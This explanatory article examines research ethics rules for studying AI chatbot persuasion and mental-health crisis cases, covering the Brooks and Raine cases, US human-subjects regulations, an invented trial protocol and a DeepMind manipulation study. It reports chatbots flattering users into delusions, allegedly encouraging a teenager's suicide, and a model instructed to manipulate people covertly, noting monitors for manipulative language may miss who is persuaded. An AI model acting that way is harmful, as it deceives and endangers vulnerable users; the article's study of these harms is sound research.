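# Research ethics limits on AI persuasion experiments and the study of chatbot crisis cases

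## What are persuasion experiments and chatbot crisis cases?

An AI chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, whose American owner, OpenAI, reports over 900 million weekly users (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*). People use chatbots to write emails and plan meals, and some also confide in them, argue with them or ask them for advice about their lives.

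Two kinds of evidence help show how chatbot conversations affect people. In persuasion experiments, researchers randomly assign people to an attempt at influence or to a comparison condition, then measure changes in belief or behaviour. Crisis cases are reports of people whose chatbot use accompanied delusion, self-harm, suicide or another psychological emergency, whether or not the chatbot caused it. The experiments can establish causes, but mostly in mild circumstances, while the causes of the grave harm in crisis cases are disputed.

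### A typical persuasion experiment

Suppose a research team wants to know whether a chatbot can change people's minds about a tax on sugary drinks. The team recruits two thousand adults through an online survey company, which pays each a small sum. An opening page explains what the study involves, and those who agree to take part continue. Each participant reads the statement "The government should tax sugary drinks" and rates their agreement from 0 to 100.

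Software then randomly assigns each participant, with equal probability, to one of two conversations with the same chatbot, each lasting about ten minutes. In one, the chatbot argues for the tax, as the researchers have instructed it to, and in the other it talks about gardening. Everyone then rates the statement a second time. Finally, in a step called debriefing, the researchers explain what they did and why, and correct any false belief the conversation may have left.

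Say the average rating in the persuasion group rises from 48 to 57, and in the gardening group from 48 to 50. The estimated effect is 7 points: the rise of 9, less the rise of 2 that happened without any argument about tax. (People do answer a question differently the second time they see it.)

How persuasive a chatbot seems depends on what it is compared with. It may seem more impressive compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic than with a good leaflet. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots boost parents’ willingness to vaccinate kids against HPV*, a news brief from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, covers a study in which short chatbot conversations made parents more willing to vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus. Well-designed public health messages might do as well or better.

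### What the coin toss buys

$Y(1)$ is the rating a participant would give after the persuasive conversation, and $Y(0)$ is the rating she would give after the gardening conversation. The effect of persuasion on her is $Y(1) - Y(0)$, which nobody can observe because she has only one of the two conversations. But the researchers can observe the average of $Y(1)$ in one group and the average of $Y(0)$ in the other. Because participants were assigned at random, the two groups should be similar, apart from sampling error, in age, politics, mood and everything else, including traits nobody measured. The difference between the two averages therefore estimates the average effect.

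Outside the laboratory, people decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot. Let $D = 1$ stand for heavy users and $D = 0$ for everyone else, let $Y$ be some measure of delusional thinking, and let $E$ mean "the average of". A survey that compares the two groups will find a gap with two parts:

$$E[Y \mid D=1] - E[Y \mid D=0] = E[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid D=1] + \big(E[Y(0) \mid D=1] - E[Y(0) \mid D=0]\big)$$

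The first term on the right is the effect of heavy use on heavy users. The term in large brackets is how much heavy users would have differed from other people even if they had used the chatbot no more than anyone else. If people who are lonely, sleepless or already unwell turn to chatbots more, that difference could be large, and the survey alone cannot separate it from the effect. Random assignment makes the difference zero on average, so a randomised experiment can support a causal claim that a survey or a collection of stories cannot.

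The result of such an experiment is still only an average, so 7 points could mean that everyone moved by 7, or that one person in five moved by 35 and the rest didn't move. Strictly, the result also applies only to the people who took part and the conversation they had. External validity is the extent to which a study's result holds for other people, settings and durations. The vaccine study shows why duration matters, since parents' willingness rose only briefly. A finding about adults who spent ten minutes on a drinks tax may or may not hold for a grieving person who talks to a chatbot every night for two months, and randomly assigning participants doesn't resolve that question.

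### Allan Brooks

The most fully reported delusion case is probably that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in rural Ontario. *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, an article in the business newsletter The Hustle, is based largely on Brooks's own account. In 2025 his son asked him for a simple explanation of pi. Brooks put the question to ChatGPT, which he had previously used for recipes and for advice during his divorce, and the conversation moved on to number theory and physics. Eight hours in, he asked the chatbot whether he was crazy. It replied that he was asking "the kinds of questions that stretch the edges of human understanding".

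Over the next 30 days Brooks became convinced that he was close to a world-changing mathematical theory. He wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police to warn them about it. He stopped eating, his work suffered, and he saw less of his sons. According to the same account, he had no history of mental illness. He later sued OpenAI.

Chat transcripts support part of Brooks's account. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites press reporting on the transcripts, which show that he came to suspect the chatbot of flattering him but continued anyway. Transcripts establish who wrote what and in which order, but they are much weaker evidence of what he was thinking or why. Brooks also recalls that the chatbot eventually told him its first priority was to keep users engaged. That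 recollection is not evidence of how OpenAI designed the product, because a chatbot can produce a fluent confession whether or not it is true. Brooks also now has a stake in how people understand the episode, since he is a plaintiff and works for a group that campaigns on the issue.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who lived in California, died by suicide in April 2025. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) reports that his death followed months of conversation with ChatGPT and more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life, according to Mills Rodrigo. Morrin also reports allegations that the chatbot gave him practical instructions and offered to help him write a note. After the case became public, OpenAI said it would update ChatGPT to recognise and respond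 better to signs of mental distress.

The death and the long correspondence are documented. The family claims that the messages amounted to encouragement, and OpenAI did not concede this by promising changes. Nobody can tell from the messages whether he would have lived if he had never used the program, or if it had answered differently. That unobserved outcome is the missing $Y(0)$ again, this time for a single person.

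### Why cause is so hard to establish

Clinicians face the same difficulty even when they have both the patient and the chat logs. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) describes a young woman whose brother had died three years earlier and who, after a run of nearly sleepless nights, hoped a chatbot could digitally resurrect him. She had never had psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality. But researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who studied the case, also list sleep deprivation, prescribed stimulants and a tendency towards magical thinking, all of which raise the risk (UCSF, 2026). The logs are ambiguous too, because ChatGPT warned her that a full download of her brother's consciousness was impossible but also told her that tools for digital resurrection were emerging.

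At least three accounts fit a history like hers. The chatbot may have made a person ill who would otherwise have stayed well. She may have been about to fall ill anyway, and the chatbot brought the illness on sooner or made it worse, a possibility that UCSF raises. Or the illness may have begun first, and the long nights at the keyboard were one of its symptoms. A single case can seldom show which account is correct. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), who include psychiatrists with similar patients in their own clinics, concede in *Technological folie à deux* that causality is difficult to infer from anecdotal reports.

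### How many cases there are

Most published counts come from the Human Line Project, a Canadian non-profit that Etienne Brisson founded in 2025 after his uncle became convinced that a chatbot was sentient. Chandra and colleagues give its total as almost 300 cases, based on an earlier press report. They also cite reporting that links serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death suits. The Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading* reports that the project had collected 414 cases from 31 countries by early May 2026. Mills Rodrigo gives the latest figure, almost 450 stories, for June 2026.

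These totals count submissions, so they include only cases in which someone connected a breakdown with a chatbot, heard of the project and decided to write in. Brisson acknowledges this selection bias. The rise from 300 to 450 could therefore reflect more crises, more publicity or both. ChatGPT accounts for most of the collection, but it also has the most users. Men outnumber women, but nobody knows whether men are more prone to these episodes or only more inclined to report them. Membership of the project's support group is a separate figure because the group also admits friends and relatives of people who have had a crisis, according to the public radio station WAER (2026).

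The collection doesn't show how many chatbot users its cases came from, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. OpenAI has published something closer to one, a finding reported by The Hustle that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of mania or psychosis. The Hustle calculates that this would be nearly 700,000 people if a billion use the product. But people also develop mania and psychosis without using chatbots, so the 0.07% includes both people whom a chatbot may have harmed and people who were ill for other reasons. At that rate, one or two of the two thousand participants in the drinks-tax study would show such signs, and random assignment could put them in either group.

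### Crisis conditions

Three features recur in the reported cases: a vulnerable user, prolonged use and emotionally intense conversation. The following sections use "crisis conditions" to mean all three together. All three appear in a suit that Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, filed in July 2026. According to International Business Times' *Man Sues OpenAI After Claiming ChatGPT Fueled Belief He Was Jesus*, he alleges that months of increasingly personal and religious conversation led him to believe he was Jesus, and that ChatGPT encouraged him to set aside his doubts when he said he feared he was deluded. He survived a suicide attempt. Lines also says he becomes much more religious during manic episodes anyway, which shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of the illness from those of the conversation.

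Vulnerability is the hardest of the three features to define. Joseph Pierre, a UCSF psychiatrist quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, considers troubling cases rare and more likely in people with existing mental-health problems, but he also sees evidence of them in people without any. Brooks seems to be one of those people. If we concluded from the harm alone that he must have had some unnoticed vulnerability, the term would explain nothing. It is more useful to define vulnerability by circumstances that can be checked beforehand, such as a diagnosis, youth, bereavement, isolation or lack of sleep.

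Prolonged use is easier to document. Morrin writes that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, and notes that OpenAI has admitted its safeguards work less reliably in long conversations. Pierre describes people who chat for hours and give up company, sleep or even food to keep going. On emotional intensity, Dohnány and colleagues write that the user's sense of a personal connection with the chatbot seems to be a key factor. Few people seem to go looking for such a connection. Brisson estimates that only about 5% of the conversations in his collection began with someone seeking therapy.

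None of the three is a proven cause. Many unhappy people presumably talk to chatbots at length about painful things without having a crisis, and the collected cases cannot show how many.

### Sycophancy

The most commonly suspected cause on the chatbot's side is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. It may come from training, because companies adjust their chatbots using people's ratings of the answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models respond sycophantically 50% to 70% of the time, but they treat it only as an order of magnitude. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it had made the chatbot extremely sycophantic.

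Sycophancy differs from persuasion in that the chatbot has no set position to promote. In the drinks-tax experiment, the researchers choose a position in advance and measure how far the chatbot moves people towards it. In Chandra and colleagues' mathematical model of sycophancy, the simulated chatbot only ever validates the opinion the user has just expressed. The user offers a hunch, the chatbot endorses it, and the user returns with a firmer version. Any confident false belief develops through this repetition. A study of how well a chatbot argues for a tax could therefore reveal very little about this process, even if it ran for a month.

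To test the loop directly, researchers would recruit people in distress and randomly assign half to a chatbot that agrees with whatever they believe and half to one that pushes back. Both groups would talk about their most painful concerns every day for weeks, and the researchers would count the breakdowns in each group. The team would normally first need approval from an ethics committee, which reviews studies on people and is called an institutional review board in the United States. The committee would probably question the choice of participants, the length of exposure and the emotional intensity, which are also what make the crisis cases alarming. A study without these features would be much easier to approve, but its results might not apply to a case like Raine's.

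## What do research ethics rules permit and forbid?

A US ethics committee would judge the study just described by the Common Rule, a federal regulation, and by the principles behind it, which a national commission set out in the Belmont Report. Neither text mentions chatbots, and both leave enough to judgement that two committees could reasonably disagree about the same proposal.

### The Belmont Report

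From 1932 the US Public Health Service studied several hundred poor Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, and left those with syphilis untreated even after penicillin became available. McKee (2023) recounts in *Human Participants in AI Research* that the study ended in 1972, after a leak to the press, and that Congress created a commission on the protection of research participants two years later. The commission's report appeared in 1979, and the full text is on the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) page *Read the Belmont Report*.

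The commission named three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those whose capacity to decide is limited. Researchers apply it by obtaining informed consent. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing likely benefits and minimizing likely harms, so researchers weigh the risks of a study against its benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, and it governs the choice of participants.

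The principle of beneficence is the main obstacle to research on chatbot crises. The physiologist Claude Bernard had argued that a researcher should not injure one person however much others might gain. The commission repeated his view but added that people cannot avoid harm until somebody has learned what is harmful, and that learning it may expose someone to risk. It therefore allowed some risky research and absolutely prohibited only "brutal or inhumane" treatment. A study with a significant risk of serious impairment needs an unusually strong justification, normally a likely benefit to the participant or, in rare cases, the volunteer's unmistakable willingness. Researchers must also reduce the risk to what the study requires and establish whether it needs human participants at all.

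The Belmont Report also accepts that the value of the knowledge gained can occasionally justify a risk to participants who do not benefit themselves, though such a study is harder to defend.

The commission had the Tuskegee syphilis study in mind when it wrote about justice. It said that people already burdened by illness should not be the first recruits for risky research that offers them no treatment, unless the research bears directly on their condition. That exception could cover a chatbot study about suicidal thoughts, but not a study about sugary drinks that recruited patients on a psychiatric ward just because they were available.

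### What a committee must find

The Common Rule turns these principles into tests. *Protection of Human Subjects*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), gives the text in force in June 2026. A committee has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. Before approving a study, the committee must find that its design minimizes risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge, and that participants are chosen fairly. The researchers must also obtain informed consent and, where appropriate, monitor safety and protect privacy. A study must meet all of these tests, so the committee cannot approve one with unreasonable risks even if the volunteers consent.

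The members count only the risks and benefits that come from the research itself, and not, for example, the risks of a therapy that patients would have received anyway. Likewise, if researchers record the conversations of people who would have talked to ChatGPT anyway, the study adds a risk to privacy and perhaps little else. But if they assign people to talk to it, any harmful effects of those conversations also count as risks of the research. Members should also disregard the long-range effects of applying the findings, so the chance that a propagandist might learn something from a persuasion experiment is not a reason to refuse it.

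How a study is reviewed depends largely on whether it carries more than minimal risk. Risk is minimal when the probability and size of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than those people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A single experienced reviewer can approve many minimal-risk studies, provided they fall into categories on an official list. Riskier studies need the approval of a majority of the members present at a committee meeting, and the committee must normally review them again at least once a year.

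The definition does not specify whose daily life counts. In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, an interview in Horizons, the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst discusses a study in which a chatbot posed as various people on Reddit, including a trauma therapist. She argues that the therapist role would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, because people do not share traumatic events in their everyday lives. But some people now confide in chatbots every day, and a committee that took their habits as its baseline might rate an emotional conversation with a commercial chatbot as minimal risk. This would be an odd result if commercial chatbots do harm some of their users, because a hazard would become easier to reproduce in a study as it became more common outside research. A careful committee would probably consider the daily lives of the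 people recruited and what the researchers had changed about the chatbot.

### Vulnerable participants

The Common Rule treats vulnerability mainly as a matter of consent. It applies the term to people "vulnerable to coercion or undue influence", such as children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity and people at an economic or educational disadvantage. The rule does not exclude them from research, but a study likely to include them needs additional safeguards, which the rule leaves researchers and committees to work out.

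An adult with depression who understands the study is not obviously in any of the groups the regulation treats as vulnerable. She may still be more easily hurt by the chatbot than other people, and the committee would have to consider that when weighing the risks. The regulation's categories cover only some of the people in the crisis cases. Adam Raine, at 16, would have counted as vulnerable, but Allan Brooks, an adult with no history of mental illness by his own account, would not.

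The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research, was revised in 2024 to broaden its idea of vulnerability. Under the new paragraph, vulnerability may be fixed or depend on changing circumstances, according to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024). This suits the crisis cases better, since a bereavement or a run of sleepless nights might make someone vulnerable for a month.

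The same paragraph requires researchers to consider the harms of exclusion. According to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards*, people consulted on the revision complained that excluding vulnerable groups by default left enormous gaps in medical knowledge about them. The revised text lets participants freely accept a risk for the good of others, but it still never allows the public benefit to take precedence over their rights and interests.

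The Declaration is not US law, and an experiment on political persuasion is not medical research. A trial that measured suicidal thoughts probably would be medical research, and its researchers could fairly cite the Declaration if an ethics committee excluded distressed people out of habit.

### The exemption for benign behavioural interventions

A persuasion experiment like the drinks-tax study can avoid most of this scrutiny. The Common Rule exempts research that combines a "benign behavioral intervention" with the collection of information from adults who agree to both. HHS (2017) published an advisory committee's reading of the exemption, with nine worked examples. This recommendation does not bind ethics committees, but it shows how specialists understood each term.

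"Adult" excludes children, so studies of teenagers' conversations cannot use this exemption. "Prospectively agrees" means that the participant knows, before anything starts, that she is taking part in research. She must be able to agree for herself, because a representative's agreement does not qualify. A full consent form is unnecessary, and the advisers thought it could be enough to tell people that they will complete a voluntary task on a computer while researchers collect data.

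A "behavioral intervention" can be a conversation, a mental task or a change in someone's physical, social or emotional surroundings. A chatbot that argues for a tax fits this definition and also meets the requirement that the intervention be "not physically invasive." The researchers may collect only spoken or written answers, typed entries, and audio or video recordings. Data from a fitness tracker would disqualify the study, so a study of whether late-night chatting reduces sleep could not use a tracker and still qualify.

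"Brief in duration" is the strictest of the terms. The advisers took it to mean a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. In one of their examples, nursing-home staff play background music every night for two weeks in the rooms of patients who agree. The advisers considered this benign but denied it the exemption because it was not brief. A ten-minute conversation every night for two weeks would not be brief either. The limit applies to the intervention but not to measurements that can be separated from it, so researchers could hold one ten-minute conversation and ask about the drinks tax again six months later.

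The terms "harmless", "painless" and "not likely to have a significant adverse lasting impact" allow boredom, nerves and other brief, mild discomfort. The advisers did not object to a study in which students struggle with an unsolvable word puzzle, but they objected to a simulated dating app on which every student is rejected by a prospective date who is really a member of the research team. Although the students know that the researchers are hiding something, many would still feel shame and humiliation, which also breaches the condition that researchers have no reason to expect offence or embarrassment. An experiment designed to produce intense emotion would probably also fail to meet these conditions, even if it took ten minutes.

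Researchers must also meet a privacy condition by recording answers anonymously, collecting nothing that would damage the participant if it became public, or submitting their privacy protections to a limited review. Identifiable chat logs about someone's mental health would usually need that review.

The exemption does not automatically exclude vulnerable adults. The advisers recommended checking whether anything about the intended participants would affect their ability to agree or make the study harmful to them in particular. An adult with bipolar disorder could well discuss the drinks tax in an exempt study. Of the crisis conditions, prolonged use always disqualifies a study from this exemption, emotional intensity probably does, and vulnerability only sometimes does.

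A researcher who wants quick approval has a reason to keep conversations short and mild, even when longer ones would be safe. Short studies also cost less, because participants are paid for ten minutes rather than two months. So even if most published studies use short conversations, that alone doesn't show that ethics committees have refused longer ones.

### Consent, deception and debriefing

When the exemption does not apply, researchers must normally tell each participant the purpose of the study, how long it will last, what will happen, the reasonably foreseeable risks and any benefits. They must also say that participants can leave at any time without penalty. If the study carries more than minimal risk, researchers must explain whether participants would receive treatment or compensation for an injury.

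Full disclosure would spoil some experiments. Trott, in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, distinguishes deception from incomplete disclosure. In a Turing test, participants judge whether they are talking to a person or a machine, so researchers can't tell them beforehand. Withholding the answer is incomplete disclosure, while telling participants that the machine is a person would be deception. The Belmont Report accepts incomplete disclosure only if the study truly needs it, researchers hide no risks that are more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing where appropriate. Researchers should also truthfully answer any direct question about the study.

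Exempt studies may use only authorised deception, in which participants agree in advance that they will be unaware of, or misled about, the nature or purpose of the research. In an example that HHS's advisers approved, restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey after their meal and are told that the researchers will reveal some aspects of the study only at the end. The researchers then randomly vary whether a service charge is suggested.

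Deception without such a warning is still possible, but a committee must first agree to alter the usual consent requirements. The same conditions apply when it waives consent altogether. The Common Rule allows this only if:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or alteration, or without identifiable information if they use any;
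- the change will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare;
- participants will receive further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

All of these conditions must hold, so a committee cannot use this provision to waive consent for a study that puts people at serious risk, however valuable the knowledge.

Hurst describes a similar way that a committee should have handled the Reddit study. She would have checked that the risk was low, that no other method could answer the question, that the knowledge was worth having, and that the researchers would inform people as soon as possible. She also expects researchers to let people withdraw their data afterwards and to get permission from whoever is responsible for the community, in this case Reddit's moderators. The US conditions for a waiver include neither requirement. Hurst gave her professional opinion in an interview, so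 her checks do not have the standing of a written code.

McKee advises researchers who deceive people to debrief them as soon as data collection ends and give them the correct information. This timing suits a ten-minute conversation. In a three-month study, participants would live with the false belief for three months, and someone who dropped out in distress might never read the correction. Whether a correction fully removes a false belief also has to be tested.

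### Whom the rules bind

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if that agency has adopted the rule. A university team with a federal grant has to comply, but a technology company that pays for its own research generally does not. The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) notes that the revised rule still does not extend even to clinical trials without federal funding. Drug companies also have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration, but consumer software mostly falls outside both sets of rules.

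Some company tests might fall outside the Common Rule because it defines research as systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge. A firm that compares two versions of its chatbot to see which one keeps more subscribers can argue that it only wanted to learn about its own product. Tests of this general kind are routine. *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* puts Google's total at more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016. Schroeder (2016) uses Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions to argue that collaborations between companies and federally funded institutions can also avoid the ethical requirements.

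Microsoft Research, in 2013, and Google DeepMind, in 2019, are among the companies that have set up their own review bodies, according to McKee, who works at DeepMind. No law requires these bodies, so a company can change or abolish its own. McKee also examined 838 papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023 that had collected new data from people. Only about 26% reported independent ethics review (54% at one conference and 10% at the other), and about 18% reported informed consent. These figures come from an AI model's analysis of the papers, and a team may have obtained approval without mentioning it. Many psychology journals require authors to disclose their ethical procedures, so even privately funded researchers have a reason to seek review if they want to publish there.

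Companies that sell chatbots therefore have the most legal freedom to vary a chatbot's personality for months and observe the effects. They can still face lawsuits if users come to harm, as OpenAI has, but only after the harm has happened, whereas an ethics committee reviews a study before anyone takes part.

### Forbidden, safeguarded or merely slow

It is easy to say that ethics rules "do not allow" research on chatbot crises. The phrase covers obstacles of very different strength.

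The rules effectively forbid some studies that no clause describes, because it is hard to see how a committee could find their risks reasonable. An example would be a trial that deliberately made people delusional or suicidal, with no compensating benefit to them. Better consent forms or more money would not make such a trial acceptable. The prohibition applies to studies that need the harm to happen, not to those that accept a small, closely monitored risk of it, as drug trials routinely do.

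The rules allow many other studies with safeguards. Researchers may be able to enrol adults with a history of suicidal thoughts, have people use a chatbot for months, or invite them to discuss painful subjects. They have to justify each choice and add protections, such as a clinician on call and rules for stopping early. These protections can affect the results, because a participant who knows that a clinician may read her messages is in a different position from Allan Brooks, who was alone with ChatGPT for weeks.

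The remaining obstacles are delay and expense. A study involving a month of daily conversation about gardening is too long for the benign-intervention exemption, but a committee would have little reason to refuse it. If nobody runs that study because the paperwork takes too long or the grant is too small, its question will stay unanswered for now, but ethics rules would still allow researchers to study it later.

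What counts as forbidden can also change as evidence accumulates. Researchers can arguably justify assigning some distressed people to a sycophantic chatbot while nobody knows whether it is worse for them than an ordinary one. Medical researchers call this uncertainty equipoise. Strong observational evidence of harm would make the assignment much harder to defend and also less necessary.

### An invented protocol

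Suppose a university team with a federal grant wants to recruit 200 adults who have had suicidal thoughts in the past month. Half will get a chatbot instructed to agree with and praise whatever they write, and half will get an ordinary one. Everyone will chat daily for three months and receive $600 at the end. The consent form describes a study of "everyday technology use", and nobody will read the conversations until the study is over. The outcome measure is the number of psychiatric crises in each group.

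The study is a clinical trial under the Common Rule because the team assigns people to conditions to measure an effect on their health. An ethics committee would have grounds to object to almost every feature of it.

| Feature | Clause (45 CFR 46) | Likely finding | Change that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of daily chat | 104(d)(3), exemption | Not brief, so not exempt | Apply for full review |
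| Recent suicidal thoughts | 111(a)(3) and (b), selection and safeguards | Allowable with a good reason and extra protection | Check capacity to consent; refer anyone in immediate danger to care; have a clinician on call |
| Sycophantic chatbot | 111(a)(1) and (2), risk and benefit | Avoidable risk, no benefit to the participant | Test a less sycophantic chatbot against the ordinary one |
| Vague consent form | 116(b) and (f), consent and waiver | Hides a foreseeable risk; too risky for a waiver | Disclose that some versions may agree too readily |
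| $600 on completion | 116(a)(2), undue influence | May keep people in a study that is hurting them | Pay smaller sums weekly, including to those who leave |
| Unread conversations | 111(a)(6), safety monitoring | Inadequate | Automatic alerts, weekly check-ins, rules for stopping |
| Crises as the outcome | 111(a)(1), sound design | Too few participants to give an answer | Measure earlier and milder signs |

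Recruiting people with suicidal thoughts probably wouldn't by itself make the study impermissible. Psychiatric researchers enrol such people under conditions that the team could copy.

Counting crises is a much deeper problem. Suppose that over three months 1% of people with the ordinary chatbot would have a crisis, and 2% of those with the sycophantic one. With 100 people in each group, the team should expect one crisis in the first and two in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

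$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With these rates, $n$ comes to about 2,300. The proposed study is therefore poor both ethically and statistically, because it would expose 100 vulnerable people to a suspected hazard and the team would probably learn nothing. A study of the right size would be worse, because its design would assume about 23 additional crises in the sycophantic group. The committee can also suspend approval if unexpected serious harm appears during the study. At either size, the team would do better to measure something that changes before a crisis, such as sleep, time spent with other people or confidence in an unusual belief, and to step in when it worsens.

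The most useful change is to reverse the comparison. The team could recruit adults who already talk to a chatbot every day, leave half of them with their usual product, and give the other half a version that agrees less readily but is otherwise the same. No participant would receive a chatbot that the researchers expected to be worse than their usual one. If the warning signs became less common in the second group, that would be good evidence that sycophancy contributes to them. It would not show that sycophancy can make a healthy person ill, and it would reveal little about chatbots more flattering than those already on sale. The less agreeable version could also do harm, because a person in despair may experience disagreement as rejection. Both groups would therefore need monitoring.

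Honest consent can also bias the results, because participants who have read that some chatbots agree too readily may discount the flattery, and the study would then underestimate its effect. The bias might be small, since Brooks continued even after he came to suspect ChatGPT of flattering him, but he is only one person. The team would not have to tell participants which version they had, just as a drug trial does not have to tell patients whether they are taking the placebo. A committee could approve the study in this form, but it could still send it back if, for example, the team had nobody to answer the alerts at night.

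## How do persuasion experiments keep participants from harm?

The invented protocol counted psychiatric crises, so it could produce a clear result only if some participants were harmed. Persuasion researchers mostly avoid this problem through their choice of topic. They can have a chatbot argue for a product that does not exist, so that nobody can act on the advice. They can use everyday questions and exclude dangerous ones. Or they can have the chatbot argue for a false claim, then correct the claim before the participant leaves. Three experiments from 2026 used these methods, and each was somewhat less realistic as a result.

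### Invented supplements, funds and charities

The largest of the three, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), comes from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a bias. Rational persuasion instead offers evidence that the person can weigh. The participants came from crowd-working platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. DeepMind's internal ethics board, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work.

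Each participant first rated a view or preference from 0 to 100. About a third then turned over a set of cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had a covert goal, such as turning the participant against a policy. In about half of these conversations, it was instructed to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. In the rest, it was given only the goal and instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. All participants then gave a second rating and were asked for a commitment in principle and for money.

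The public-policy studies used real questions, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public places. Participants could sign a petition and give part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a fictitious campaigning organisation, and they could not leave the browser window to look it up. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between two invented funds, one steady and one risky. They could ask to consult a financial adviser and stake an extra dollar on a replay of past markets, but the replay was never run. In the health studies, participants chose between two made-up supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. They could ask to consult a health adviser or trade some of their bonus for a few days' supply.

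Using invented products protects participants well, because someone who leaves the study convinced of the merits of a nonexistent sleeping tablet cannot buy it. The most that anyone seemed to risk was a few dollars. The session ended with a debriefing that included a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

Participants are harder to protect when the policies are real, because a new opinion about facial recognition can outlast the study. The quiz could show that participants understood what had been going on, but not whether they returned to their old opinions. The results cannot show this either, because participants gave their last ratings before the debriefing.

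### Results by domain

The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards and crossed the midpoint of the scale. "Much more convinced" covers people who began neutral or in agreement and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| Domain | Outcome | Chatbot told to manipulate | Chatbot given only a goal | Cards |
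|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| | Much more convinced | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| | Signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| | Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | Changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| | Much more convinced | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| | Asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| | Staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health | Changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
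| | Much more convinced | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| | Asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| | Paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The chatbot did best in finance. With the manipulative version, the odds that a participant changed sides were 3.4 times as high as with the cards, and people were more willing to stake real money. In public policy, the chatbot shifted opinions and got more signatures, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. Health was the weakest domain. The manipulative version changed more minds than the cards did, but the version given only a goal was worse than the cards at making people more convinced. Neither version detectably changed what people did.

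The health studies do not show that people are hard to manipulate about their health. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the cards in these studies, written as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its built-in safeguards made it stick closely to its instructions. A preference between two sleeping tablets is also very different from the health questions in the crisis cases.

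Results also differed by country, with 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries showing a significant difference. If results about supplements don't carry over from Britain to India, there is little reason to expect them to apply to a person in the third week of a breakdown.

In the policy studies, 30.3% of the chatbot's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when it was not, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with slightly less change of mind, possibly because the model used them most on people who were already resisting. These findings matter for safety because a research team that monitored its chatbot for manipulative language might not notice which participants it was persuading.

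### Where the DeepMind team stopped

The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Akbulut and colleagues chose outcomes less severe than that, mainly for ethical reasons. Citing the Belmont Report, they write that it is not defensible to induce real harm in experiments on people. They also wanted to detect several kinds of harm, and they argue that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

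Ethics also limited how adversarially the chatbot could behave with people. The team could instruct the model to be more adversarial in a separate set of conversations with simulated users. Even the openly manipulative condition was therefore milder than it could have been, and the figures in the table are not an upper limit on what the model can do.

The rules about who could take part are less clear. Neither the main text nor the appendices mention screening for mental illness, distress or any other vulnerability. The 10,101 adults very probably included some with depression or a history of psychosis. But the researchers did not report results for them separately, and a few unusual reactions would barely change averages across so many people, so the study does not show how vulnerable participants reacted.

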